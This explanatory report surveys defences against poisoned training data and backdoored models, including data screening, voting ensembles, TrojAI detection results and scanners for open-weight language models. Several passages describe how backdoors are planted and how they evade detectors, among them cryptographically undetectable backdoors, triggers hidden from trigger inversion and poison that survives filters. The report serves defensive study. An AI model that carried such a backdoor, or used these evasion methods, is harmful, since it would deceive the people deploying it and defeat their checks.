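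The software part of the list can be very long. Cesarano and Monperrus examined 48 open-source projects that make up a typical AI system. They found 4,664 direct dependencies (other packages the projects need), and following the chain led to 11,508 packages with about 392 million lines of code. A team needs software to produce and search a list of this size. Attackers have exploited such dependencies. Early in 2026, they compromised one dependency of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting to language models, and used it to publish a release that stole passwords and keys.

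Lists of model components are less mature. Someone might merge two models from different companies, then fine-tune the result on answers from a third. Cesarano and Monperrus say existing frameworks for signed build records can't represent a model with several parents from different organisations. Until they can, a buyer should ask the supplier to describe the model's ancestry in plain words, and refuse the model if the supplier can't name its base model.

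The last item is documentation of the training data, which is most useful when the team can search the data itself. If the developer gives only broad categories, such as "web text" and "code", the team learns little more than whether the model suits its purpose. Even a complete list doesn't prove that the developer trained these weights only on that data.

Longpre and colleagues found that most Hugging Face downloads in 2025 were of models without such documentation, but their figure doesn't cover signatures or bills of materials.

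The agencies also suggest pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a model before use, which can break up a program hidden in the weights and may reduce some kinds of poisoning. These methods are not a reliable defense against backdoors, since some backdoors survive extensive fine-tuning.

### Whether open models are riskier than closed ones

CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* states a common view in its title, and part of it is clearly right. Anyone can download an open model, alter it and publish the result, as happened in the demonstrations. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model, because customers reach it only through the provider's service and don't have its weights.

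But an altered copy leaves the original unchanged. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* argues that a hostile version has a different checksum, so a team that fetches only the official release is unaffected. With a closed model, the provider can change what it serves at any time, and the customer has no file to compare. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, with no public record of changes and no way to return to the earlier version. Nobody suggests that this was poisoning, but it shows how much a closed model can change without its customers being told.

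The two blogs disagree most about inspection, though their claims are compatible. Semgrep says that an expert can take apart an ordinary program and work out everything it does, even without the source code, but that nobody can do this with a model. flyingpenguin replies that comparing weights and examining a model's internal signals both require the weights, which only open models provide. Having the weights allows more tests, but no test yet gives a complete account of what a model will do.

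Semgrep and flyingpenguin also both cite a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson, who described a compiler (a program that turns source code into software) altered to plant a backdoor in everything it built, including later versions of itself. Reading the source code would not have revealed the backdoor. Semgrep concludes that users have to trust everything that went into making a model. flyingpenguin notes that programmers later found they could defend against this attack by building the same software with an independent compiler and comparing the results. The equivalent for a model would be to retrain it from documented data. That requires open data as well as open weights, and the results are harder to compare because two training runs don't produce identical files even when nobody has tampered with them.

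For a customer, the practical comparison is between three options.

| | Official open release | Someone's altered copy | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could have tampered with it | The developer's staff and suppliers, or an intruder | The same people, and whoever altered the copy | The provider's staff and suppliers, or an intruder |
| Can the customer keep one version? | Yes | Yes | Only if the provider offers this, and on its word |
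| Can an outside expert examine the weights? | Yes | Yes, and compare them with the original | Only with the provider's permission |
| Who answers for a fault? | A known developer, though its licence may disclaim liability | Often an anonymous account | The provider, as far as the contract says |

An altered copy of an open model is the riskiest choice, and much of the evidence against open models concerns these copies rather than official releases. An official open release is easier to check than a closed model, but the customer has to do the checking or pay someone to do it. A small company that would never examine the weights gains little from having access to them. It may be safer with a closed provider that accepts responsibility in a contract, promises notice of changes and allows an independent audit. A team with the necessary skills can get better evidence from an official open release,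 especially one with published training data.

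## Screening a training set for poisoned samples

With good records, a team can find every page from a known hostile website in its training data. Screening is harder, because the team has to find poisoned samples without knowing who planted them or what they do. Many teams filter their data for quality but don't screen it for poison, and quality filters may not remove poisoned samples.

### Why quality filters let poison through

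A quality filter typically looks for spam, duplicates, the wrong language and badly written text. A well-written poisoned sample has none of these faults.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested several filters in *Anti-AI in the Wild* on the output of Poison Fountain, the service that gives AI companies' crawlers text and code with hidden errors. They read a sample of the code and found real defects, such as broken logic, in 66.5% of it. They then ran the code through a copy of the filters used for StarCoder2, an open model for programming. The filters kept 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Of the sampled code that passed, 65.2% was defective, so filtering made almost no difference.

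The service's text passed less often, at rates from 0.1% to 50.8% depending on the set of filters, but no filter rejected it for being wrong. Most of the text that failed broke a formatting rule that removes genuine technical documentation even more often. One program that scores quality rated 42.6% of the service's text good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English web pages. The researchers also tested three published sets of poisoned samples, and their pass rates were within 6.4 percentage points of those for clean versions of the same samples.

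Some of this material has already reached training data. Common Crawl saved 14 documents from Poison Fountain's own address in the first half of 2026. A page of nonsense from another tool, built to trap crawlers, is in FineWeb, a public pretraining set. These are tiny amounts, but Zhang and colleagues checked only a handful of addresses, most of which people had disclosed on Reddit.

To catch errors in a sample's code or factual claims, a filter would have to run the code and verify the claims, which takes far more work than checking the format. Even then, it would miss a backdoor sample in which every statement is true.

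### What a flag is worth

Poison is so rare that even a good detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a training set has 260 million documents, about the size of the largest in the experiments by Souly and colleagues if a document averages 1,000 tokens. An attacker has poisoned 250 of them. A filter catches 95% of the poison and wrongly flags 1% of the clean documents:

clean documents flagged: 0.01 × 260,000,000 ≈ 2.6 million

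poisoned documents flagged: 0.95 × 250 ≈ 238

Only about one flagged document in 11,000 is poisoned. Any single flagged document is therefore almost certainly clean, and no team could read all 2.6 million flagged documents to find the 238 poisoned ones. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) makes the same point about document collections that chatbots search, and recommends using its detector as a first check rather than to block documents automatically.

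The filter is still useful because the team can drop every flagged document without knowing which ones are poisoned. It then loses 1% of its clean data and leaves about 12 poisoned documents in the training set, far fewer than the 100 that weren't enough for the attack to work in the pretraining experiments.

An attacker who expects the filter can plant more documents, but would need about 5,000 to get 250 past it. At the 0.13% success rate estimated for web comments, that would take nearly 4 million attempts, compared with about 190,000 without the filter. This makes poisoning much harder, but the number of attempts needed falls quickly if the filter catches a smaller share of the poisoned documents.

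| Share of poison caught | Left of 250 poisoned documents | Documents needed for 250 to remain |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | about 12 | 5,000 |
| 60% | 100 | 625 |
| 3% | about 242 | about 258 |

A team can measure a filter's catch rate only on poisoned samples it already has. A filter that catches 95% of the samples from a known attack may catch almost none from a new one. The last row of the table is close to what some recent tests found.

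A filter's flags are easier to check by hand when the dataset is small. If 50 of a company's 50,000 support conversations are poisoned, the same filter flags about 500 clean conversations and 48 poisoned ones. About one in 11 flags is correct, and one person could read all the flagged conversations in a few days, but this works only if the reader can recognise the poison.

### Removing outliers

The simplest statistical method is to remove the samples that differ most from the rest. For numerical data, a program can measure how far each sample lies from the average of its class and drop the farthest few percent. For text, a common measure is perplexity, which a nonsense trigger word tends to raise.

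Outlier filtering assumes that poisoned samples look unusual and clean ones don't. Clean data often looks unusual too, so a filter may discard a regional dialect or the only records of a rare disease. Filtering also needs a reliable reference for what is normal. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) note in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* that an earlier outlier method became much less effective without a trusted clean dataset to learn from.

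Poison can also look more normal than the clean data. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* tested a perplexity filter on three sets of examples, with the filter set to flag at most 5% of the clean ones. It caught 2.8% of the poison in one set and none in the other two, because the poisoned examples were more fluent. In those two sets, a poisoned example had lower perplexity than a clean one more than nine times in ten. A filter for unusually fluent text might have caught much of the poison, but the team would have had to guess that fluency was the sign to look for.

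Other 2026 results are little better. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several anomaly detectors on 100 poisoned samples mixed with 5,040 clean mathematics examples. Most of the detectors found no poison in most configurations. The best scored 0.378 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of poisoned samples a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct.

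### Spectral signatures

Instead of looking at the samples themselves, a team can look at how a trained model represents them. Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers. If a trigger strongly predicts a label, training tends to amplify the numbers that respond to it, so poisoned samples may stand apart inside the model even when they look ordinary from outside. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this into a procedure:

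1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. For every sample with a given label, record the list of numbers R(xᵢ) from one of the later layers.
3. Subtract the average list R̄ for that label.
4. Find v, the direction in which the results vary most.
5. Give each sample the score ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)².
6. Remove the samples with the highest scores, repeat for every label, and train a new model on the rest.

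The tests used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training pictures in each of its ten classes. With 250 poisoned pictures in one class, the procedure removed all of them in half of the tests and left 57 in the worst one. In that worst test, the attack success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% for a model trained without poison. Removing only some of the poisoned pictures was enough, as in the calculation with 12 documents.

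The team has to supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples, and the procedure then removes one and a half times that number from every class. With a limit of 250, it removes 375 pictures from each of ten classes, or 3,750 in total, about 7.5% of the set. It removes the same number even if none are poisoned. In these tests, accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed.

A bigger problem is that the method depends on the poison share. Let Δ be the distance between the average clean sample and the average poisoned one, and let σ be the largest spread of either group in any direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the two groups if

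Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where ε is the poison share within the class. At a share of 5%, a distance of 11σ is enough. At one in a million, the formula asks for about 2,400σ. This condition is sufficient rather than necessary, but the reason behind it is general. Poison adds about εΔ² to the variance in the direction that separates the groups. With Δ at 11σ and a 5% share, that is about 6σ², so this direction stands out clearly. At one in a million it is about 0.0001σ², which disappears among the ordinary differences between samples.

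Backdooring a language model takes a roughly fixed number of poisoned samples, so the samples become harder to find this way as the training set grows. Pretraining text also has no class labels to divide it by. A team can partly solve both problems by screening each source separately. Poisoned documents that make up a millionth of the whole collection could be 5% of the pages from one website if the attacker concentrated them there.

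Another reason to keep sources apart is that screening may discard more clean data when they are mixed. *TraceGuard* (2026), a newer method for captioned pictures, removed 5% to 10% of each clean set from a single source, but 20% of a clean set that mixed several. Its selection rules did not reliably detect when a set contained no poison.

The method also fails if the model represents poisoned samples much like clean ones. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports that spectral signatures found none of the 100 poisoned pictures in most tests with such samples, even though the researchers specified which class to search and let the program flag 135 of the 800 pictures.

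### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues also looked inside a model, but sorted the samples into groups instead of scoring each one. They trained a network on the suspect data, recorded the output of its last hidden layer for every sample, and grouped these records by the label the network gave. A poisoned stop sign labelled as a speed limit sign should produce a different pattern from a real speed limit sign, because the network reaches the same answer for a different reason. They then compressed each record to fewer numbers and split each group into two clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that puts nearby points together.

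K-means always produces two clusters, even from clean data, so the team still has to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues suggest three checks:

- **Size:** A clean class tends to split into roughly equal halves, while a small cluster suggests poison.
- **Fit:** A number called the silhouette score measures how well two clusters describe the data, and a high score is suspicious.
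- **Retraining:** The team trains a new model without one cluster, then asks it to label the missing samples. If it mostly gives them a different label from the one they came with, they are probably poisoned.

In tests of the method on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, k-means put more than 99% of the poisoned samples in a separate cluster from the clean ones. The team can also inspect the clusters by eye. When the researchers made a mosaic of one suspicious cluster of images labelled "speed limit", it showed stop signs with a sticky note on them.

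Screening by clustering assumes that the data has labels, that less than half of a class is poisoned and that the poisoned samples form their own cluster. The last assumption is less likely to hold when the share of poison is smaller. K-means searches for the split that most reduces the sum of squared distances between the points and their cluster centres. Splitting off m poisoned samples at distance Δ from the centre of the clean ones reduces this sum by about mΔ². Cutting a bell-shaped cloud of n clean samples with standard deviation σ in half reduces it by about 0.64nσ². In a class of 5,000, splitting off 250 poisoned samples therefore gives the larger reduction if they lie more than 3.6σ away, but five samples would have to be more than 25σ away.

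Later tests were less encouraging. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) warns that subtle triggers, such as one altered pixel in a CIFAR-10 picture, may leave poisoned and clean samples mixed together. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that many clean sets of pictures got higher silhouette scores than sets with backdoor samples. But Tran and colleagues removed most of the poison in their single-pixel tests, so one method may catch a sample that another misses.

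### Working back from a bad answer

When a model gives a strange answer, the team can try to trace it to the training samples responsible. Most methods build on the same dot product of gradients that predicts whether clean training will weaken a backdoor. The team computes the dot product of the gradient for the strange answer and the gradient for each training sample. A large positive result means the sample made the answer more likely, so the team inspects the samples with the highest results. In 2017 Koh and Liang adapted a more exact version, called influence functions, to neural networks, which also accounts for how the rest of the training data would pull the parameters back.

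Calculating a gradient for every sample takes roughly as much computing as training on the whole set once. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) instead train the model slightly towards the answer they want to trace, and separately away from it, then measure which training samples' losses change most. This did better than earlier methods in their tests, but they still call the general task of tracing answers to training data a fundamental open problem.

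The rankings can be misleading. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which a sample's estimated influence corresponded only weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting it. Tracing is also hard to evaluate on real data, because nobody knows which samples are poisoned. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) therefore tests its methods on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using poison that the researchers planted themselves.

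Tracing also requires a bad answer to start from, so it can't find a backdoor that nobody has triggered. It is most useful after an incident, when the team also has good records. If the records show that the suspect samples came from one forum, the team needs to calculate a few thousand gradients instead of millions.

### Asking a language model to review the data

A language model can review each sample and judge whether it belongs in the training set. It can catch problems that statistical tests miss, such as an answer that recommends disabling a security check. This works only if the harm is visible in a single sample and the model has enough knowledge to recognize it.

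Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the same instructions that people had followed when checking Poison Fountain's output. The models' agreement with the human verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The people agreed with each other at 0.92. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, a language model judged whether each example was safe, relevant and responsive. This screening was also largely ineffective, because the poisoned examples resembled ordinary ones.

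A reviewer can't find some kinds of poison by looking at any single sample, as with the number lists in the work on subliminal learning. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found poison that survived all 11 data-level defences they tested.

Reviewing a whole pretraining set with a language model also takes a lot of computing. Reading a token takes about a third as much computing as training on it, so a reviewing model as large as the new one would add about a third to the computing needed for pretraining. A fine-tuning set of 50,000 conversations takes little computing to review, and a language model is a reasonable choice for the first pass. The team can test it with planted samples, like any other filter.

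### Training many models that vote

Screening will miss some poison, so a team may want a training method that limits what the remainder can do. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into k separate parts and trains one model on each. A fixed calculation on each sample determines which part it goes into, so adding one sample never moves the others. All k models classify each new input, and the most common answer becomes the prediction.

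An attacker who adds or removes one sample changes only one part of the training set, and so at most one vote. Suppose 50 models classify a photograph, with 34 votes for "horse", 10 for "dog" and 6 for other animals. Each addition or removal can move at most one vote from "horse" to "dog", which narrows the gap of 24 by two. After 11 such changes, "horse" still leads by 23 to 21. A twelfth could produce a tie at 22, which a fixed rule decides. So no 11 additions or removals can change the answer, whatever the samples contain. Altering an existing sample counts as two changes, because the altered version may land in a different part.

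In general, if the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the guarantee is

(n₁ − n₂)/2

rounded down, or slightly less if the tie rule favours the runner-up. It can never exceed half the number of models. The team doesn't have to know whether the data contains poison, and the guarantee also covers inputs with a trigger, as long as the vote on that input is wide enough.

The price is accuracy, because each model learns from only a fraction of the data.

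| Training set | Models | Accuracy | Changes tolerated for at least half of the test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (60,000) | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, attacker can change only labels | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

For comparison, the ordinary single models that Tran and colleagues tested got about 92% of CIFAR-10 right. More models don't always give a better guarantee, because weaker models disagree more and the votes become closer. The results in the last row are much better because the attacker couldn't touch the pictures, so every model could learn from all of them and only the labels had to be divided. A team that trusts its pictures but not its annotators should consider this version.

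Researchers have since improved the guarantees. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each sample to train several models according to a fixed plan, and *Run-Off Election* (2023) adds a second round of voting. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) examines the models' internals to calculate how much wrong labels could change them, instead of assuming that one wrong label always changes a model's vote.

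### How far the guarantees reach

The largest training set used to test such a guarantee appears to be a version of ImageNet with 1.28 million small pictures in 1,000 classes. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) made each model narrower as they added more models, to save computing.

| Models | Accuracy | Total training time | Time to classify 50,000 pictures |
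|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 5.3 hours | 15 seconds |
| 3 | 35.9% | 3.7 hours | 29 seconds |
| 16 | 18.3% | 2.9 hours | 119 seconds |

Training took less computation, but using the models took more. With 16 models, the guarantee covers at most eight changes, and few teams would give up two-thirds of their accuracy for that. Voting also gave some protection beyond the guarantee. With 32 poisoned pictures and a large, visible trigger, the attack success rate was 70% against one model and 23% against 16. With 384 poisoned pictures, it was about 97% or more for both.

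Guarantees for language models are newer and cover only fine-tuning. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) fine-tuned 500 copies of a 1-billion-parameter model, each on 100 of 50,000 examples of choosing the right software tool. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the group pick a particular wrong tool. That is almost the maximum possible with 500 models, but the group chose the right tool only 67% of the time. An answer that is guaranteed to be stable can still be wrong, because many models can agree on a wrong answer.

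Getting an answer from all 500 copies took 150 seconds on one processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running the copies in parallel removes the delay but not the extra computation. The copies also start from the same base model, so a backdoor planted there could change every vote.

Longer answers are harder to protect, because one changed token can alter everything after it. Ghitu and Wicker also split a set of human preference data among 20 copies of a chatbot, using models of up to 4 billion parameters. The best voting scheme could guarantee an average of about eight tokens if an attacker changed one sample, and about one token if the attacker changed nine. Voting worked much better in practice than these guarantees suggest, cutting the attack success rate from 49% to 6% in the worst case they tested, with 10% of the preference data poisoned.

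Nobody has extended these guarantees to pretraining, because splitting the data among enough models would leave each one very small. To be certain that 250 poisoned documents could not change the result, a developer would need at least 501 models and a unanimous vote. Splitting 260 billion tokens among them would give each about 520 million, roughly enough to train a model with 26 million parameters at the usual 20 tokens per parameter. The smallest model in the 250-document experiments was more than 20 times as large.

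Voting is more practical for a narrow classifier with plenty of data, such as one that sorts a company's support messages by topic. The company can divide the data by customer account instead of by message, so that all messages from one account go to the same model. The guarantee is then measured in accounts, and someone who controls ten accounts can change at most ten votes, however many messages they send.

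## Testing a trained model for hidden behaviour

Screening and voting both require access to the training data. A company that downloads a finished model rarely has this access, so it has to look for a backdoor in the model itself.

### Why ordinary tests miss a trigger

Suppose a trigger occurs in one ordinary input in a million. The chance that n random test inputs include it at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^n

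If a hidden behaviour appears in one test in a million on average, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of triggering it. A 95% chance takes about three million tests, and somebody still has to notice a wrong answer among the three million.

A careful attacker will pick a trigger that never occurs by accident, so random testing almost certainly won't find it. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10^15 three-word phrases, and trying them all at a thousand prompts a second would take more than 30,000 years.

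If a model handles 10,000 random inputs without failing, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about three in 10,000 such inputs. This estimate doesn't cover attacks, because an attacker chooses when the trigger appears.

Researchers have developed two main kinds of test. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. Much of the evidence on both comes from TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. TrojAI began work in 2020, and Reese and colleagues published its final report in January 2026.

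### Weight analysis

In an image classifier, the last layer has one row of weights for each class. It multiplies the features found in a picture by each row, and the class with the highest total wins. If a trigger has to turn pictures of every kind into "dog", the "dog" row must produce a high total alongside the features of horses, cars and everything else. It therefore tends to collect unusually large positive weights. A TrojAI team from the University of California, San Diego, based a simple test on this:

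1. Add up the weights in each row of the last layer.
2. Find the gap between the largest sum and the next largest.
3. Divide that gap by the difference between the largest and smallest sums.
4. Flag the model if the result exceeds a threshold, preferably one set using similar models known to be clean or poisoned.

Suppose nine of ten classes have sums from 10 to 12 and "dog" has a sum of 17. The result is 5/7, or 0.71, while ten numbers drawn from a bell curve would rarely give more than 0.5. The test needs almost no computing and no pictures. But it assumes that one trigger works on every class, so a backdoor that only makes the model label horses as dogs might not make the sum for "dog" stand out.

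A more general approach is to train a second model to tell clean models from poisoned ones. One version subtracts a reference model's weights from each model's weights, picks the 1,000 weights that best separate the two groups, and fits a simple formula to them. The usual score is the AUC, the chance that the detector rates a random poisoned model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. This version scored 0.99 on a set of image classifiers.

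The detector works best when all the models started from the same pretrained weights. If they started from random values, the same feature may be in a different position in each model, so comparing weights by position is of little use. Sorting the weights in each block by size partly solves this. In one test on models trained from scratch, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. But sorting discards useful information, and for one group of fine-tuned models it lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80.

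The main drawback of weight analysis for a buyer is that the detector needs to be trained on many similar models already labelled clean or poisoned. It also tends to work less well on larger models. A large model has many parameters that its main task barely uses, so a backdoor can consist of tiny changes spread across them.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion starts from the idea that a planted trigger is a shortcut. Making a clean model call every picture a dog should require changing much of each picture, but in a poisoned model a small patch is enough. Neural Cleanse, an early method that influenced much of TrojAI's work, searches for such patches:

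1. Choose a class, such as "dog", and collect some clean pictures of other things.
2. Put the same random patch on all of them.
3. Calculate how a small change to each pixel of the patch would affect the model's answers, and adjust the patch to make "dog" more likely.
4. Keep adjusting it, with a penalty for size, until a small patch works or the search stops improving.
5. Repeat for every class, and flag the model if one class needs a much smaller patch than the others.

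If x is a picture, p the pattern and m a mask that is 1 where the patch covers the picture and 0 elsewhere, the patched picture is

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p

and the search minimises

loss(x′, "dog") + λ·(size of m)

The loss is small when the model answers "dog", and λ sets how strongly the search favours small patches. Unlike weight analysis, the search gives the tester a candidate trigger to try on new pictures.

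The search takes a lot of computation. K-Arm, a later method, cuts the search time by 62% to 99% by concentrating on the classes whose patches are shrinking fastest. It still tries the other classes, because the patch for the attacker's chosen class may shrink slowly at first. In one poisoned TrojAI model, that patch was larger than many others until the fifth round.

Text is harder to search because a word can't change gradually as a pixel can. Some methods therefore insert a weighted blend of every word in the vocabulary, adjust the weights, and slowly force the blend towards a single word.

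BAIT, a method for large language models, searches for the attacker's chosen answer instead of the trigger. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence learns that each word of it strongly predicts the next, so once it has the first token, it will often continue with the rest even without the trigger. BAIT adds each token in the vocabulary to the end of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues with the same text almost regardless of the prompt. It therefore has to try only tens of thousands of starting tokens rather than every possible phrase. On 125 language models, about half with backdoors, BAIT's average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods. It depends on the attacker wanting a fixed answer, so it is less suited to a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code in many different ways.

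An attacker who expects trigger inversion could also hide a backdoor from it by changing how the model responds to inputs close to the trigger, as a TrojAI team at Indiana University showed.

### What TrojAI found

TrojAI's evaluators, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, which the programme calls Trojans. The models ranged in size from a few simple layers to 9 billion parameters. The evaluators left out models that were too inaccurate, because ordinary mistakes can look like a backdoor.

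In each detection round, the organisers published some models, labelled clean or poisoned, and kept others hidden. Research teams submitted their detectors as software packages, and NIST ran them on machines with no network connection, so the teams couldn't examine the hidden models by hand or copy information out. Many rounds also had a second hidden set, to reveal whether a team had tuned its detector to the first through repeated submissions. Later rounds provided fewer labelled examples, in some cases just one clean model and one poisoned one.

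The table gives the highest AUC that Reese and colleagues report for each kind of test. A range means the best score varied between rounds.

| Type of model | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.99 (one round) | 0.86–0.93 |
| Object detection | 0.75–0.96 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Language tasks, such as judging sentiment or answering questions | 0.77–0.97 | 0.92–0.95 |
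| Agents that navigate simulated worlds | 0.95–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Malware and network-traffic detection | 0.72–0.99 | 0.71–0.99 |
| Large language models | – | 1.00 |

The perfect scores for agents in the last column came from measuring how each part of the input affects an agent's decisions, without reconstructing a trigger. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially for larger models.

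A detector with an AUC of 0.93 can still be unreliable in practice. If the scores of clean and poisoned models follow bell curves of equal width, it catches about two-thirds of poisoned models when set to flag 5% of clean ones. Half of TrojAI's models were poisoned, but if only one in 1,000 models on a public hub were, only about one in 75 models flagged at the same setting would have a backdoor.

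Detectors often performed worse on models unlike those they were built for. The evaluators ran detectors from each of three successive image-classification rounds on the models from the other two. One team's detectors did well on models from their own round but poorly on those from the rounds before and after, despite the task being the same. Another team's later detectors held up better, which suggests that exposure to more varied models helped. The weight-analysis method that scored 0.99 on image classifiers scored 0.96 on object-detection models that shared one dataset and two designs. On a later, more varied set, it scored 0.52, barely better than guessing.

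The teams had to do significant extra work to move their methods from images to language. Some methods transferred more easily within a single type of model. The method for agents scored 0.99 in one simulated world and 0.98 in another without adjustment, and BAIT repeated its perfect score on a revised set of language models at the first attempt.

Using several detectors helps. For one image round, the evaluators combined 17 detectors from three teams, and the result was more accurate than combining the detectors of any single team. A buyer who can afford two scanners should therefore choose ones that work in different ways.

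Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved problem and a "security crisis", despite the perfect scores in the last row of the table. Those scores come from a round with only 12 hidden models, in which the poisoned models used fixed sentences as triggers and answers. An attacker could instead use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as the trigger, which leaves no particular phrase to find. Reese and colleagues consider traditional methods obsolete against such attacks because there are too many possible inputs to search.

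### Flaws that nobody planted

Some models that nobody has poisoned still respond to accidental triggers. If most of the cows in a model's training pictures are in fields, the model may learn to associate grass with cows and mislabel other animals standing on grass. Reese and colleagues call such flaws natural Trojans. They come from shortcuts in the training data, but an attacker who discovers one can use it in the same way as a planted trigger.

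To see how often detectors might be reacting to these flaws, the evaluators looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had misjudged. These made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in nine of the 12 rounds they examined, and 1% to 3% in the other three. In one round, which used 11 datasets, half of the misjudged models had been trained on the same one. This is consistent with a shared flaw in the data, but it could also mean that the detectors worked poorly on models trained on that dataset. The evaluators did not establish which of the models contained natural Trojans.

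The evaluators also searched directly for patches that would make traffic-sign classifiers fail. In poisoned models, the search sometimes rediscovered the planted backdoor. Of the highly effective small patches on signs the attacker had targeted, 73% produced the wrong answer the attacker had chosen. Excluding these rediscoveries, clean and poisoned models were about equally vulnerable to the patches found. The remaining patches worked less reliably than the planted triggers, which almost always succeeded. A patch that works almost every time is therefore better evidence of an attack than one that works half the time.

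A natural flaw can exist without a patch. The evaluators trained a model to identify buildings and other sites in satellite pictures, and found that its error rate for military facilities differed markedly for pictures taken between eight and nine in the morning. They also describe a hypothetical model that has learned to associate football pitches with schools. Someone could then disguise a military base as a school by building a football pitch there.

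Ex-Ray, another TrojAI method, is designed to separate natural triggers from planted ones. It compares the features that a suspected trigger activates with those that normally distinguish the two classes. For example, a face-recognition model might distinguish Alex from Brian by their noses. If a patch makes the model mistake Alex for Brian by imitating Brian's nose, the patch exploits a real difference between them and is probably natural. Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of several existing detectors by up to 41%.

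A positive test result may reveal a real weakness without showing that anyone tampered with the model, so it is poor grounds for accusing a supplier. A buyer deciding whether to use the model has less need to know the cause. If the candidate trigger works reliably and an outsider could present it to the finished system, choosing another model is usually safer than trying to remove the flaw.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

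Better detectors can't solve the problem completely. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a classifier for a customer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find. Their two constructions differ in what the tester is allowed to see.

The first method can add a backdoor to any model and hide it from a tester who can only send inputs and read the answers. The altered model checks whether an input contains a valid digital signature and, if so, gives the answer the attacker chose. To set off the backdoor, the tester would have to forge a signature without the attacker's secret key, and the proof that the backdoor stays hidden assumes that no efficient program can do this. A tester who can examine the model's internals may still notice the part that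 checks signatures.

The second construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has the complete model and all its training data. It applies to some simpler models that pass their inputs through a layer of random numbers and learn only how to use the results. The attacker uses the agreed data and training procedure but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a secret pattern. The proof assumes that no efficient program can tell these from ordinary random numbers. A customer could block this particular attack by supplying the random numbers and checking that the model contains them.

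These proofs show that no scanner can guarantee to find every backdoor, but some backdoors may still be detectable. Both constructions require an attacker who controls the training itself, not just someone who plants comments on web pages. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) takes the position in its title that backdoors planted through training data are not of this kind. Even if that is right and these backdoors can be detected in principle, a test that finds them may not exist yet.

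In 2025 Goldwasser and three co-authors presented a defence meant to remove backdoors without detecting them first. Reese and colleagues think this kind of work could get around the difficulty of perfect detection.

### Scanners for open-weight language models

Several scanners for open-weight language models came out in 2026, including one that Microsoft announced in February. Its developers told The Hacker News (2026) that it uses three observable signals and keeps false alarms low.

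The scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorise some of their training samples. It has the model generate text without a prompt, which may reproduce pieces of the poisoned samples, and looks for strings that recur. It then ranks these strings by how they affect the model's output and its attention, the internal calculation that sets how much each token influences the others.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the results for models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output and flagged none of 13 clean ones. In a harder test with six models that wrote insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of them. The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but 13 models is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean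 model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

The memorisation method may also miss triggers that vary. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested it on a backdoor that responded to prompts showing an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor. It was a plain question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have triggered the backdoor. The question ranked second on the paper's measure of suspicion, behind a meaningless string of digits.

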